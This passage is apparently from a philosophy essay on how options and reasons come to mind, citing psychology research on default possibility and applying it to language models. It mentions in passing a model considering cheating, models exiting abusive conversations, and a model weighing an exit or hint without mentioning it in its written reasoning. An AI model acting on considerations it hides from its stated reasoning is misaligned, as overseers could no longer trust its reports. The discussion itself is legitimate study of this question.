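Whether a person like Jones thinks to question one of her reasons could also depend partly on what happens to occur to her. The important question is probably whether later reasoning can correct a bad start. The model that began with 20 binary digits later got 19, checked its calculation, and worked out why 20 was wrong. That looks like judging, although the model sampled every sentence. A model that refuses nine times in ten when honesty comes up first, and complies nine times in ten when loyalty comes up first, seems to follow its first thought without weighing it against anything.

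We could test this by giving the model both considerations in both orders. If it refuses 70% of the time whichever comes first, it is probably comparing them. If it goes with the first one each time, it generates considerations but does little to judge between them. A company could also have the model sample five separate openings and read them all before it answers. The probability that at least one raises honesty is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 0.92, compared with 0.4 for a single opening. Chance would then have much less influence on which reasons the model weighs, and the answer would depend more on how it weighs them.

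### What comes to people's minds

Research suggests that the possibilities that come to people's minds reflect both what they think is average and what they think is ideal. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, asked people for the first number they thought of for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person might watch in a day. Other people estimated the average or the ideal amount. For 26 of the 40 quantities, the number that came to mind fell between the average and the ideal.

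In a second experiment, 400 people read about a made-up hobby called "flubbing". They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it in a week, with a grade for how healthy that amount was. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when more flubbing was healthier and 34 when less was healthier. Their estimates of the average amount they had seen differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

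The answers fitted a formula in which the probability that an amount comes to mind depends on how common it is multiplied by how good it is. A formula that added the two fitted less well. In one version of the experiment, 75 minutes was about one-seventh as common as 45 minutes, but according to the fitted formula it was also about seven times better, so the two were about equally likely to come to mind.

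Bear and colleagues used an exponential curve for goodness, so their formula is close to the one for training on rewards. AlphaZero's search also favours moves that are both probable and good. A partly random generator that favours common and good ideas seems useful in all three cases, though the resemblance doesn't show that the processes are the same.

The effect doesn't appear in every task, however. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*, a 2025 study of children and adults, found that ideals influenced people's first thoughts when the task had a positive focus, but had no effect at any age when the focus was negative.

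Bad actions may not seem possible at first. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), Phillips and Cushman report three studies of what people treat as possible by default. According to Imperfect Cognitions (2017), people who had to answer quickly were more likely to judge immoral events impossible and, to a lesser extent, irrational ones. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect for immoral actions in *The moral landscape of war*.

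*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, published in TheScienceBreaker, explains this as a way to save time, since the number of possible actions is endless and immoral or irrational ones are rarely good solutions. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

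### Alternatives that never come up

If people overlook most of the things they could do, does an alternative that never comes up in someone's reasoning count as one of their options? Ordinary judgements support both answers. Phillips and Cushman found that when people judge whether someone was forced to act, they rely on their quick sense of what is possible rather than their more reflective one. For example, we might say that a clerk had to resign because the only way to keep the job was to cheat customers. The clerk could have cheated, but we don't count that as an alternative.

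This gives the endorsement view less support than it seems to. That view also leaves out alternatives that the agent would reject, but it relies on reflection to remove them. In these studies reflection added options, because people who first said that an immoral act was impossible realised on further thought that it was possible.

A better test is whether a reminder would be enough. If a colleague had mentioned the seventh consideration to Jones before she telephoned, she would have chosen Chicago. She already had the offer and knew how to accept it, so Chicago was an option even though her best reason for choosing it hadn't occurred to her. Likewise, writing a candid letter is an option for a model that never thinks of it but weighs the idea sensibly when a user suggests it. The secret exit is different, because the model couldn't work out the command however long it reasoned.

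An agent can have an option and deserve no credit for not taking it. A model that never thinks of cheating may be more trustworthy than one that considers it every time and declines, but it hasn't resisted cheating the way Sen's fasting man resists eating.

The difference also matters for welfare. Suppose two models can leave abusive conversations, and each leaves 1.8% of them. The first thinks of leaving in only 2% of these conversations, but then leaves 90% of the time. The second thinks of leaving in every conversation and nearly always decides to stay. Both have the option to leave, but the first rarely considers it, so a reminder in each conversation might raise its exit rate to about 90%. The second would probably carry on as before.

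The reminder would be a more reliable test than the models' written reasoning, because a model could take the exit into account without mentioning it, as happened with the professor's hint.
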